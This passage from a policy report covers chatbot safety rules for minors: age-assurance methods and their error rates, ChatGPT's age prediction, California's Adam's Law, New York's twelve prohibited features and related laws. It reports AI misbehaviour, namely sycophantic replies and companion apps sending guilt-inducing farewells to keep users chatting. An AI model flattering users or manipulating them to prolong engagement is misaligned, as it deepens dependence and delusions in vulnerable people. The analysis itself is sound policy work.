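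*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a law-journal article that supports a reporting law, acknowledges that police visits can startle people and escalate into serious harm. It proposes that experts screen the content first, which would reduce the risk but not remove it. Storyboard18 reports that critics fear "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. Someone with access to another person's account could cause this deliberately by typing threats into it.

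Reports to the police would also include people who are frightened of their own thoughts. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love that horrify them and that they have no wish to act on. They may find it easier to describe these thoughts to a chatbot than to a doctor, but if they expect a visit from the police, they may tell nobody. Someone who is moving towards violence and wants help to stop may stay silent for the same reason.

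Geist argues for more transparency instead of more police reporting. The two are compatible, but transparency should come first, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its reporting threshold is too high or too low. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people looking at these safety systems are those who make money from them. OpenAI could start by publishing how many of its referrals led to a police visit, how many of those visits found a real threat, and whether anyone was hurt.

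## Checking users' ages

An operator must know or suspect that a user is a minor before it can alert a parent or give the chatbot the extra instructions that prevented many failures in the SAFE-Teen tests. Engineers and lawmakers call any method of establishing a user's age "age assurance". It matters most to people who think chatbots are unsafe for some users and acceptable for others.

There are developmental and legal reasons to treat minors separately. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) cites research showing that teenagers differ from adults in how they perceive risk, control impulses, respond to peers and manage emotions. Parents also have legal authority over their children that nobody has over an adult, so a rule letting them switch off a 14-year-old's chatbot at bedtime would be ordinary, while a similar rule for adults would be very strange.

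### How the methods work

With self-declaration, the user types a date of birth or ticks a box. A child who wants the adult version can type an earlier year, though honest answers are still useful.

To check an identity document, software reads the date of birth from a photo of a passport or driving licence and usually compares the picture with a live selfie. This gives an exact age, but it shuts out people without documents and collects the most sensitive data.

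Facial estimation requires only a selfie. A model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age from features such as skin texture and bone structure. Because the estimate can be off by several years, operators are supposed to leave a margin around the legal limit. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), a report on a trial funded by the Australian government, gives the example of a service for adults that could admit anyone who appears to be 21 or over, refuse anyone who appears to be under 15, and ask everyone in between for other proof of age.

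A phone or app store can also send apps the user's age range. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain how this will work under California's Digital Age Assurance Act. The operating system asks for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then gives each app one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The app's developer never needs the user's birthday. But the bracket is only as accurate as the age entered during set-up, and it may not be available when a person opens the chatbot in a web browser.

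Finally, an operator can infer age from behaviour or records. The Age Assurance Technology Trial lists clues such as school year, electoral enrolment and patterns of device use. The user does not have to do anything, but the software has to analyse adults as well to find the children.

### How often facial estimates are wrong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial estimation on millions of official photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) gives results for 33 algorithms in its August 2025 update. One test imitates a "Challenge 25" rule, under which software admits anyone who looks 25 or older and asks everyone else for further proof. The table shows the share of people at each age who were estimated to be at least 25 by the algorithms with the lowest, middle and highest error rates for 17-year-olds.

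| Algorithm's developer | Aged 14 | Aged 17 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia (lowest) | 0.1% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% |
| Ondato (middle) | 1.5% | 7.8% | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| AIlu (highest) | 24.6% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 71.7% |

Idemia's algorithm let very few minors through, but it would send 97% of 18-year-olds and about 90% of 20-year-olds to another check, which in practice often means showing an identity document. Facial estimates are more useful for older adults, such as a 45-year-old, who can avoid showing a passport.

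Error rates also vary between demographic groups. One algorithm from the company Innovatrics wrongly passed 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa, 1.4% of those born in East Asia, and none of the 17-year-old boys in the sample born in Eastern Europe. These photographs came from immigration offices, where the lighting is good and people face the camera, and the algorithms made more mistakes on poorer images. NIST did not test make-up or disguises. In its May 2026 update, the lowest Challenge 25 error rate was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

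The Australian trial included lower age limits, which matter for chatbots because ChatGPT's teenage version starts at 13. The best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. With a minimum age of 13, the systems of seven providers rejected 24% of 13-year-olds and admitted 63% of 12-year-olds, 47% of 11-year-olds and 45% of 10-year-olds. These results don't support the claim by the Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran the trial, that such a check reliably rejects children of 11 and 12. A service for over-13s would have to plan around users who are at least 16 to get 95% of its decisions about eligible users right, so the youngest teenagers would need some other proof of age.

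### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI began predicting the ages of ChatGPT users in January 2026. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software considers signals such as the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. Its prediction can override the date of birth the user gave. When the software is unsure, OpenAI applies the safer, teenage version. Predictions can change, so an adult may find their account in the teenage version after months of ordinary use.

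Since August 2026 that version has been called ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says it covers anyone the software estimates to be under 18 and anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17. It has stricter rules on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence, and it reminds users to take breaks. The chatbot is not supposed to use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It also has several features for schoolwork, including a reminder that encourages pupils who seem to want a quick answer to work through the problem.

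Parents with a linked account can set quiet hours, and the alerts they receive now also cover signs of an eating disorder. Parents still cannot read the conversations, so a teenager in ChatGPT for Teens uses the chatbot unsupervised nearly all the time.

Adults whom the software mistakes for teenagers can appeal through Persona, an outside company, by submitting a live selfie, an identity document or, in some countries, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Adults who don't appeal can still use the teenage version without proving their age.

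OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that the predictions are "not perfect" but gives no error rates there. According to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report cited by The Decoder, the system had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, at a time when ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. If that rate held across all of them, about 12 million minors a week were getting the adult version. The system may well have improved since. It also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teenage version and disliked having to give up some privacy to get out.

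OpenAI should publish both error rates together. A company can make either one look excellent by letting the other get worse.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors. Its age check catches 90% of minors and misjudges 5% of adults:

- 100,000 × 0.90 = 90,000 minors in the teenage version, and 10,000 missed
- 900,000 × 0.05 = 45,000 adults in the teenage version

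The teenage version therefore has 135,000 users, and a third of them are adults. The same arithmetic makes most crisis alarms false, but the share of people wrongly flagged is smaller here because minors are much more common than users in crisis.

The operator could make the check stricter. If it caught 98% of minors but misjudged 15% of adults, it would miss only 2,000 minors but put 135,000 adults in the teenage version, where they would outnumber the minors. Which setting is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A misjudged adult loses some features and can appeal, while a missed minor loses protection and has no reason to report the mistake.

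Appeals correct many of the cases in which adults are mistaken for minors. If 80% of the 45,000 misjudged adults proved their age, only 9,000 would be left, about one in eleven of the people in the teenage version. But if all 90,000 minors the system had correctly identified also appealed with a selfie, and the check wrongly passed 5% of them, another 4,500 would get the adult version, raising the number of unprotected minors from 10,000 to 14,500. A selfie check therefore needs a wide margin for error, which means some people would still have to show identity documents.

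### California's Adam's Law

Under many state laws, a chatbot company must give minors special protection only if it knows, or has reason to know, that they are minors. California dropped that condition in SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law applies to companion chatbots, but Eichen and Leong, whose law firm advises technology companies, think it will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots too. It defines a companion chatbot by whether the system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, regardless of how the company markets it.

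The law lets operators either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. Operators that determine ages must use the device signal where they can. Where the signal doesn't establish a user's age, they must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law, for which the state's attorney general is writing regulations. The draft regulations don't accept self-declaration, but they allow facial estimation, identity documents, and cryptographic methods that reveal only whether someone is a minor.

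According to the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that protects everyone must keep the children's time limits on for each user until it actually knows that the person is an adult. Someone who uses a chatbot at work would reach the two-hour daily limit before lunch, so most general-purpose services will probably check ages anyway. An operator that bars minors must check ages and publish how it does so, but is exempt from most of the other duties.

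Operators that admit minors must do the following from 1 July 2027:

- **Risk assessment.** Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, they must assess the risk of physical, financial and severe psychological harm to children, as well as privacy intrusions and unlawful discrimination, and take reasonable steps to reduce it.
- **Safety policy.** They must publish an outline of how the chatbot prevents these harms and how it responds when it detects one.
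- **Default settings.** Memory across conversations and push notifications must be off. A single session can last one hour, and total use can reach two hours a day.
- **Parental controls.** A linked parent must be able to change each of these defaults, and to block access completely for a child under 16.
- **Behaviour.** They must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from, among other things, encouraging self-harm, expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively or encouraging reliance on it for emotional support.
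- **Data and advertising.** They may not sell a child's personal information or use what a child reveals about themselves in a chat to target adverts.

The rule on memory has sensible exceptions. An operator may still carry forward information it needs to keep a child safe, such as a note about an earlier crisis. It may also leave memory on for users aged 16 and 17 if it has effective controls to stop memory from weakening the safeguards.

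Independent auditors must also check whether each operator complies. The full audit reports stay confidential, but operators must publish a short summary, and the attorney general can demand the full report for cause. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032. The American Innovators Network had complained that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft. The exemption addresses that complaint, but it probably covers many makers of specialised companion apps, which did worst in the Singapore tests. It would have been better to base exemptions on the results of companies' risk assessments than on revenue.

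| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect |
| 1 July 2027 | Risk assessments, safety policies, crisis protocols, defaults, parental controls, and limits on data and adverts |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for the first test of the controls with children and parents, and for a public complaints system run by the attorney general |
| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audit of existing chatbots, with another every two years |
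| 1 January 2032 | Smaller operators lose their exemption from audits |

The law appears to leave a gap in California's rules for minors. It repeals the older rules, such as a break reminder every three hours, without delaying the repeal. As written, those rules end on 1 January 2027 and their replacements begin six months later.

### Parental alerts and time limits in the enacted text

Descriptions of Adam's Law differ on whether an operator must alert a parent when a child is in danger. Earlier drafts may explain part of the confusion. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026 required an operator to notify a linked parent within 12 hours, by default, if there was a substantial risk of harm.

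The enacted text is more flexible and makes it optional to alert a parent before any harm occurs. When an operator determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, or do both. It can notify a parent only if this does not risk serious harm to the child, and it must do so as soon as practicable and tell the child that it is doing so.

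If an operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with its chatbot, it must notify a parent, if practicable, and keep the relevant records for at least three years. The duty to notify has no explicit exception for a child who would be in danger from the parent. The law also doesn't require operators to let a child name another adult to receive alerts.

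The time limits are also easy to misdescribe. They are defaults that a parent can change, for example to let a child revise with a chatbot for three hours. If no parent has linked an account, nobody can change them. Similarly, GovBuddy's summary mentions an annual risk assessment, but the enacted text requires one before each new release or substantial change.

Colorado's 2026 chatbot law covers more products than California's. It requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public, whether or not the service can act as a companion. The practical difference for companies may be small. Eichen and Leong read Colorado's draft regulations as accepting largely the same age-estimation techniques as California's.

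### The Paxton ruling

Age checks in the United States must also comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In June 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires a commercial website to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of its content is sexual material harmful to minors. Six justices reasoned that a state may keep such material from minors, that checking ages is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults is incidental. They therefore asked only whether the law served an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The three dissenters wanted a stricter test because adults have a right to see the material.

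The majority's reasoning depends on minors having no constitutional right to that kind of sexual material. They do have a right to most other speech, and in 2011 the Court struck down a California law banning the sale of violent video games to minors. *Paxton* is therefore good support for an age check before sexual roleplay with a chatbot, but much weaker support for one before a conversation about algebra or about a quarrel with a friend.

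Defenders of Adam's Law can point out that it doesn't ban minors from chatbots and that it offers operators an alternative to checking ages. They can also argue that a time limit or a memory setting regulates a product's design, not speech. Opponents can answer that a two-hour limit on a source of information restricts what a teenager may read. Under *Paxton*, not every age check on adults violates the Constitution, but the ruling doesn't settle whether these limits regulate design or speech.

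### Leaks and lost anonymity

Age checks create new collections of identity documents, which attract thieves. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an attack on an outside contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor had used the images to review appeals about age.

A chatbot could create a far larger collection. If 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are minors, misjudging 5% of the rest would put 55 million adults in the teenage version. Each would have a reason to send Persona a selfie or a passport. Deleting the images within seven days greatly reduces what a thief could steal at any one time, but companies have to actually delete them. Biometric Update reported that the Australian trial found some providers building tools to let police or regulators retrace how a person had proved their age, which could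 mean keeping unnecessary data.

Supporters of age checks can reply that an operator doesn't have to learn who its users are. Two of the providers in the Australian trial estimated age on the user's device, and California's device signal gives the chatbot company only an age bracket. Such methods are a good answer to the worry about leaks, which is a reason to prefer them to uploaded documents.

Anonymity is harder to preserve when the operator predicts age from behaviour. Most adults never have to show a document, but only because software keeps analysing when they use the chatbot and what they discuss. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once Persona has verified it, so an adult who is eligible for that check can either show their face once or let the software keep predicting their age. Neither option is ideal for someone who wants to tell a chatbot a secret. The operator already processes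 the conversation, so the prediction doesn't give it any new text, but it does add a judgement about the user that they didn't ask for.

### Teenagers who evade the check

A teenager can get around age checks by borrowing a parent's phone, asking an older sibling to take the selfie, or running a model without age checks on a home computer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's own wellbeing advisers warned that minors would inevitably find ways around its protections. Under Adam's Law, only a parent may change the default settings, but the text doesn't specify how an operator should confirm that the adult on the linked account is the child's parent rather than a 19-year-old friend.

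Evasion makes age checks less effective but not useless. Many teenagers will not bother to evade them, particularly if the teenage version is good at helping with homework, and those who stay on that version are better protected if it really is safer. (The Youth AI Safety Institute's tests suggest that ChatGPT's teenage mode still needed improvement in October 2026.) The more serious worry is that the share of minors a system catches may overstate the share of vulnerable minors it protects, because a lonely 15-year-old who is attached to a chatbot character has a stronger motive to get round the check than a classmate who wants help with French. An operator could test this by comparing how often its crisis detectors flag minors it identified at once and minors it identified only later.

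### What an eighteenth birthday shows

People can still fall into delusional spirals after they turn 18. Eugene Torres, who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe, was an adult with a job. Psychosis often first appears in the late teens or twenties, so some people will move to the adult version at about the age when their risk is rising. Age-based restrictions also apply to level-headed 17-year-olds who may not need them.

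Supporters of age limits usually argue that age is easier to define than vulnerability. Societies accept similarly crude age limits for driving and alcohol. An operator that instead tried to assess every user's mental health would need far more intrusive data than a date of birth, and would often be wrong.

That defence justifies an age limit only for measures that override a person's own choices, such as alerting a parent or capping daily use, not for ordinary safeguards. A chatbot that avoids flattery and responds properly to a suicidal message is better for a 30-year-old too, and has little downside for them. California already applies this principle in part by requiring companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users of any age. Operators should extend the other teenage protections to adults wherever adults would lose nothing by having them. This would also reduce the harm done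 when an age check is wrong.

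## Limits on time, memory and companion-like behaviour

Monitoring, crisis escalation and age checks all depend on recognising a user's distress or age, and software often gets this wrong. Operators can also limit the product itself, for example by capping the time people spend on it, deleting the personal details it stores or preventing it from declaring love. These limits don't depend on detecting risk, so they can help people whose distress would go undetected, but they also restrict people who were never at risk.

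### What each time limit could interrupt

The common usage limits act on different parts of the feedback loop behind delusional spirals.

| Limit | How it could interrupt the loop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | The user pauses and may reconsider the belief | The user can dismiss it and carry on |
| Session cap | The conversation stops growing, so less one-sided text shapes the next reply | Stored memory or a pasted summary can carry the belief into a new conversation |
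| Night-time pause | The user sleeps and may judge the replies better in the morning | Someone in distress at 3 a.m. loses a listener |
| Daily total | The user gets fewer agreeing replies and has more time for other people | The user can switch to another chatbot |

A cap alone mostly slows the loop. In the earlier illustrative calculation, 25 agreeing replies raised a user's confidence in a fear from 1% to 49%. A cap of five such replies a day would spread them over five days instead of one evening. The delay helps only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a good night's sleep or a talk with a friend who disagrees.

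Session caps also fit poorly with how people in spirals have used chatbots. The median conversation in the Stanford-led study of chat logs had only 14 messages, so a one-hour cap would rarely have ended one. A daily cap would affect more of these users, though not all. Someone who exchanged 20,000 messages with a chatbot over 100 days would have averaged about 100 exchanges a day. At a minute each, those would take 100 minutes, which is within the two-hour default that Adam's Law sets for children in California.

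### Evidence from games and social media

Researchers have hardly tested time limits on chatbots. OpenAI announced break reminders for ChatGPT in August 2025 without publishing any results. The 28-day trial by MIT and OpenAI can't show that cutting someone's hours would help them, because it didn't randomise how long people used the chatbot.

The largest test of compulsory limits comes from video games. In 2019 China restricted under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on most days and three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from 2.4 billion player profiles. They found no credible reduction in heavy gaming. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in a given week after the rule as before it, but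 they had decided in advance to treat any change smaller than a doubling as unimportant. Their analysis of the stricter limits China introduced in 2021 did not change the conclusion.

This is discouraging, but the data did not identify which players were children. The rule applied only to minors, so a real fall in their playing time could have been hidden by adults who played as much as ever. The study also can't show whether the limits were useless or whether companies enforced them badly and children borrowed their parents' accounts. Chatbot operators would face the same problems, and a teenager who runs out of time can also move a conversation about a break-up to another chatbot much more easily than they can move a half-finished game.

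Limits that people agree to look more promising. For *No More FOMO* (2018), Hunt, Marx and colleagues randomly assigned 143 students to cut Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day or to carry on as usual. After three weeks, loneliness and depression had fallen more in the group with the limit. But these students had signed up for a study, and someone who believes a chatbot is revealing the truth about the universe may not agree to a limit. The results may also not carry over to chatbots, which differ from social media in many ways.

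### Who reaches the limit

A two-hour cap would interrupt a teenager who spends three hours revising chemistry with a chatbot, but not one who spends 40 minutes at midnight asking it who is following them. Exempting schoolwork would require the operator to examine what people talk about, so the limit would depend on the same kind of detection as monitoring does.

A time cap can also end a conversation at a critical moment. Someone might spend 55 minutes working up the courage to mention abuse and then learn that their hour is over. The operator could reduce this risk by letting the current exchange finish and by keeping a crisis line, a counsellor and any trusted contact available after time runs out. Giving unlimited time to anyone in distress would be less sensible, because the people at greatest risk would then spend the longest with the chatbot, and some users would learn that mentioning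 suicide gets them more time.

Break reminders have the fewest drawbacks, and lawmakers have adopted them readily. California's first companion law, from 2025, requires operators to recommend a break every three hours to users they know are minors (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026). Since 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human (WSHU, 2025).

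Most people would never see a reminder that appears only after three hours, since even the heaviest user in the 28-day trial averaged less than half an hour a day. Those who do see it may already know they are talking to a machine, as Weizenbaum's secretary did.

### Making a chatbot agree less

Time limits do not change a chatbot's replies, whereas reducing sycophancy does. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card (August 2025) reports that, in tests with prompts that invited flattery, 14.5% of GPT-4o's replies were sycophantic, compared with about 5% for the main GPT-5 model. In early measurements of real ChatGPT conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

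That is a large improvement, and it reached everyone who used the new model, without anyone having to identify vulnerable users. However, OpenAI evaluated its own product, and it measured flattery rather than delusions or deaths. The remaining flattery might matter, since one sycophantic reply in ten was enough to increase spirals in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

The change also put off many users, who complained that GPT-5 was cold when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave paying subscribers the old model back within days. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found a similar preference in experiments about conflicts between people. Participants who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, yet they rated those replies more highly and were more inclined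 to use the chatbot again. A company that reduces flattery may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a good reason for a rule that binds every company.

A chatbot's agreement should depend on the evidence, so making it agree less often is also not enough. A chatbot that disagrees nine times out of ten, whether or not the user is right, is no more informative than one that agrees that often. If the user's colleagues really are excluding them from lunch, automatic scepticism would be wrong and rather cruel. When the chatbot has only the user's account, it can ask what else might explain what happened.

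### Claims of feelings, farewells and endings

The Stanford policy brief also recommends that chatbots state clearly that they are not sentient and do not form romantic or platonic relationships, because most of the people whose delusional spirals the researchers studied believed their chatbot was sentient and had formed a strong bond with it. The brief does not measure the effect of such a rule. SAFE-Teen provides some evidence, since instructions to avoid emotional dependence greatly reduced failures of that kind, though only with simulated teenagers.

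There is better evidence about how companion chatbots respond when people try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot replied with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving. In experiments with US adults, such messages increased chatting after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment, so users would lose very little if these messages were banned, though companies would lose some of the time people spend on their apps.

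A chatbot can also end the conversation itself. In August 2025 Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, but instructed them not to do so when someone might be about to harm themselves or others. The exception matters because a person in crisis may experience the ending as another rejection.

In a delusional spiral, starting a new conversation may work better than just ending the current one, because some models in Nicholls and colleagues' experiment tended to get worse as the delusional history grew. An operator could close the old conversation, open a new one without its text, and carry over only a short note about the warning signs. A determined user could still paste the old material back in.

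### New York's twelve prohibited features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the most detailed set of design limits into law on 28 October 2026. Under New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), an operator may not provide a minor with a chatbot that does any of the following:

1. suggests that it is human, alive or able to feel emotions
2. implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
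3. presents replies as its own opinions or makes emotional appeals, even at the user's request
4. flatters the user or behaves sycophantically
5. brings up the user's emotions when the user's message did not call for it
6. uses health or other personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session
7. deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
8. simulates companionship or deceives minors in some other way that the attorney general has identified in regulations
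9. promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse
10. encourages secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
11. puts engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails
12. produces or facilitates sexually explicit material

Despite the word "companion" in its title, the law covers any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, a description that fits ChatGPT. Systems that businesses use internally are exempt. Tools for customer service, research or technical assistance are exempt only if they cannot respond on other topics, which gives a legal advantage to the single-purpose "Chatbot for X" that Snover proposed.

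The law also affects adults, because an operator may offer them the listed features only after checking their age. It cannot simply accept a user's word that they are over 18. An adult who declines the check gets the children's version. Companies must offer several ways to verify age, at least one of which does not depend solely on a government ID (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*).

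Business groups object to this breadth. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier draft, the Business Council of New York State complained that the bill covered homework tools, language-learning apps and accessibility software that pose none of the dangers of companion chatbots. Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, calls the law deeply flawed and argues that its vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026). These groups have an obvious interest, but some of their criticism is fair, because a language tutor that remembers which verbs a child gets wrong is very different from a chatbot that acts as a girlfriend.

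### Where helpful replies could break the law

The ban on flattery has no exception for mild praise. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the legislature dropped that condition. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, said it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Her organisation gives the example of a chatbot telling a child that it is proud of them for disclosing something, and a child who has just described abuse may need to hear something similar.

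Some of the other rules are easier to follow than critics suggest. If a pupil asks what the chatbot thinks of an essay, it can say that the second paragraph lacks an example, without presenting this as a personal opinion.

The ban on unprompted emotional questions is more worrying, because models already respond poorly to indirect signs of suicide risk. When a teenager only hints at being at risk, a good reply often includes an unprompted question about how they feel. A cautious company might instead train its chatbot to answer only the literal question. The attorney general can write regulations under the law, and should use them to clarify that asking whether a child is safe is not a violation.

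### The twelve-hour limit on personal information

There is a good case for limiting memory, because a chatbot can store a user's passing suspicion as a fact. A chatbot that remembers everything a user confides may also feel more like a friend, and a child may find it harder to leave.

LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Hochul said at the signing that chatbots would no longer be allowed to keep sensitive information about a minor's health. The law's text is narrower, because it restricts how a chatbot uses the information, not whether the company stores it. It is also hard to apply, because when a child returns to an old conversation, the operator would have to remove personal details more than twelve hours old from the text that the model receives. The operator would need software to identify which details are personal, or could remove everything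 from the day before to be safe, including a half-finished essay. The law does not define a "session" either, so it is unclear whether closing the app for ten minutes starts a new one.

Brinsa recounts a hypothetical from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child tells a chatbot about a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The chatbot may not be allowed to use that information about the allergy to warn the child.

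The same problem is more dangerous when a user has suicidal thoughts. If a 15-year-old describes a suicide plan on Monday and asks an ambiguous question on Wednesday, Monday's message may be the only sign of danger. New York's text lacks the safety exception in California's Adam's Law, and the legislature should add the same exception. Until then, a company might argue that a separate monitor may use the old information even if the chatbot may not, but a court might not agree.

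### Penalties and the starting date

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can ask a court to stop a violation, award damages, order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, and impose a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

The law does not specify how to count violations, and it applies to a prohibited feature that appears "at any point" in an interaction. Suppose a chatbot sends 10 million replies a week to minors in New York and flatters them in one reply out of 100,000. If a court treats each of those 100 replies as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $2.5 million a week. No language model is free of rare failures, so every company that admits minors would probably break the law sometimes. How often companies were penalised would depend largely on the attorney general's restraint. California's approach is more realistic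 because it requires reasonable measures and has auditors check them.

Reports give different start dates for the New York law. The bill's text gives 1 January 2027, as do Levy, LaCasse and Yanes. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news story that gave 1 June 2027, and warns that the governor's approval memo might change the date. Such a memo can record an agreement to amend a law after the governor signs it, which could explain the later date. But the memo cannot amend the law by itself, so the date is 1 January unless the legislature passes an amendment.

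### Washington and China

Washington's HB 2225 takes effect on the same day but covers less. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists exclusions for general virtual assistants, some business and gaming bots, and narrow educational tools. Companion chatbots must disclose that they are artificial at the start of an interaction and every three hours, or every hour for minors. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, even when a user asks, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

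The most useful part of the Washington law requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from using "manipulative engagement techniques" to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. These techniques include prompting a child to come back for emotional support and simulating loneliness or guilt when the child wants to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found similar behaviour on companion apps. Restricting these techniques is better than restricting flattery in general, because a tutor can praise a correct answer without trying to keep the child online.

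Washington also lets injured users sue, whereas New York leaves enforcement to one office. According to BillTrack50, violations of the Washington law count as unfair or deceptive practices under the state's consumer protection act.

China's rules have been in force since 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies published them on 10 April, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. The rules cover services that simulate a human personality and offer sustained emotional interaction (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). Providers may not offer virtual companions or romantic partners to minors, CGTN (2026) reported, and they are liable if they break the rules.

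The best-known time limit in the Chinese rules comes from the first draft. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use and a requirement that users can leave easily. The prompt would remind users to take a break without capping their time, and the draft does not show what the final rules require.

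| Law | Services covered | Main limits for minors | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Nearly any conversational AI | Twelve prohibited features, including flattery and use of older personal information | 1 January 2027 |
| Washington HB 2225 | Companion chatbots, with exclusions | Hourly reminders, and reasonable measures against sexual content and manipulative engagement | 1 January 2027 |
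| China's interim measures | Human-like services with sustained emotional interaction | No virtual companions or romantic partners | 15 July 2026 |

The difference in coverage matters most for a teenager who uses a general-purpose chatbot as a girlfriend. New York's law regulates the chatbot's replies, so it applies whatever the company calls its product. In Washington and China, protection depends first on whether the service counts as a companion or an emotional service, which a company can dispute.

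## Bans, supervised-only use and liability

If talking to a chatbot alone were dangerous whatever its design, time limits and less flattering replies would not be enough, and lawmakers would have to bar access or require supervision. Either would be extremely hard to enforce for a billion adults, so actual and proposed bans mostly cover a particular age group, place or purpose. Liability leaves access open but makes operators pay for harm they cause.

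### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

In October 2025, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced its own ban on open-ended chat for under-18s, to take effect by 25 November, Fortune (2025) reported. Until then, it limited them to two hours of chat a day at first, and less as the date approached. The company also introduced new age checks and promised teenagers other ways to use the characters, such as making videos and stories.

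For a minor who stays locked out, the ban prevents every harmful reply from those chats, including replies that no detector would have caught. Companion apps did so badly in the Singapore tests that this is a real gain. But the effect also depends on what the teenager uses instead. Judging by the same tests, a teenager who switches to ChatGPT is probably safer, but one who switches to Replika may gain little.

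The ban does not affect adults or minors who pass as adults. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) describes questions about the age checks and the wider harms of chatbots, although child-safety advocates praised the ban.

Suddenly losing a chatbot companion may also be risky. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some young people might harm themselves when the ban took effect. She asked the state to issue a public service announcement. Character.AI responded that it was phasing in the change and had given users lists of other forums and mental health resources.

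### Proposed federal bans

In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for everyone under 18 in the United States. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

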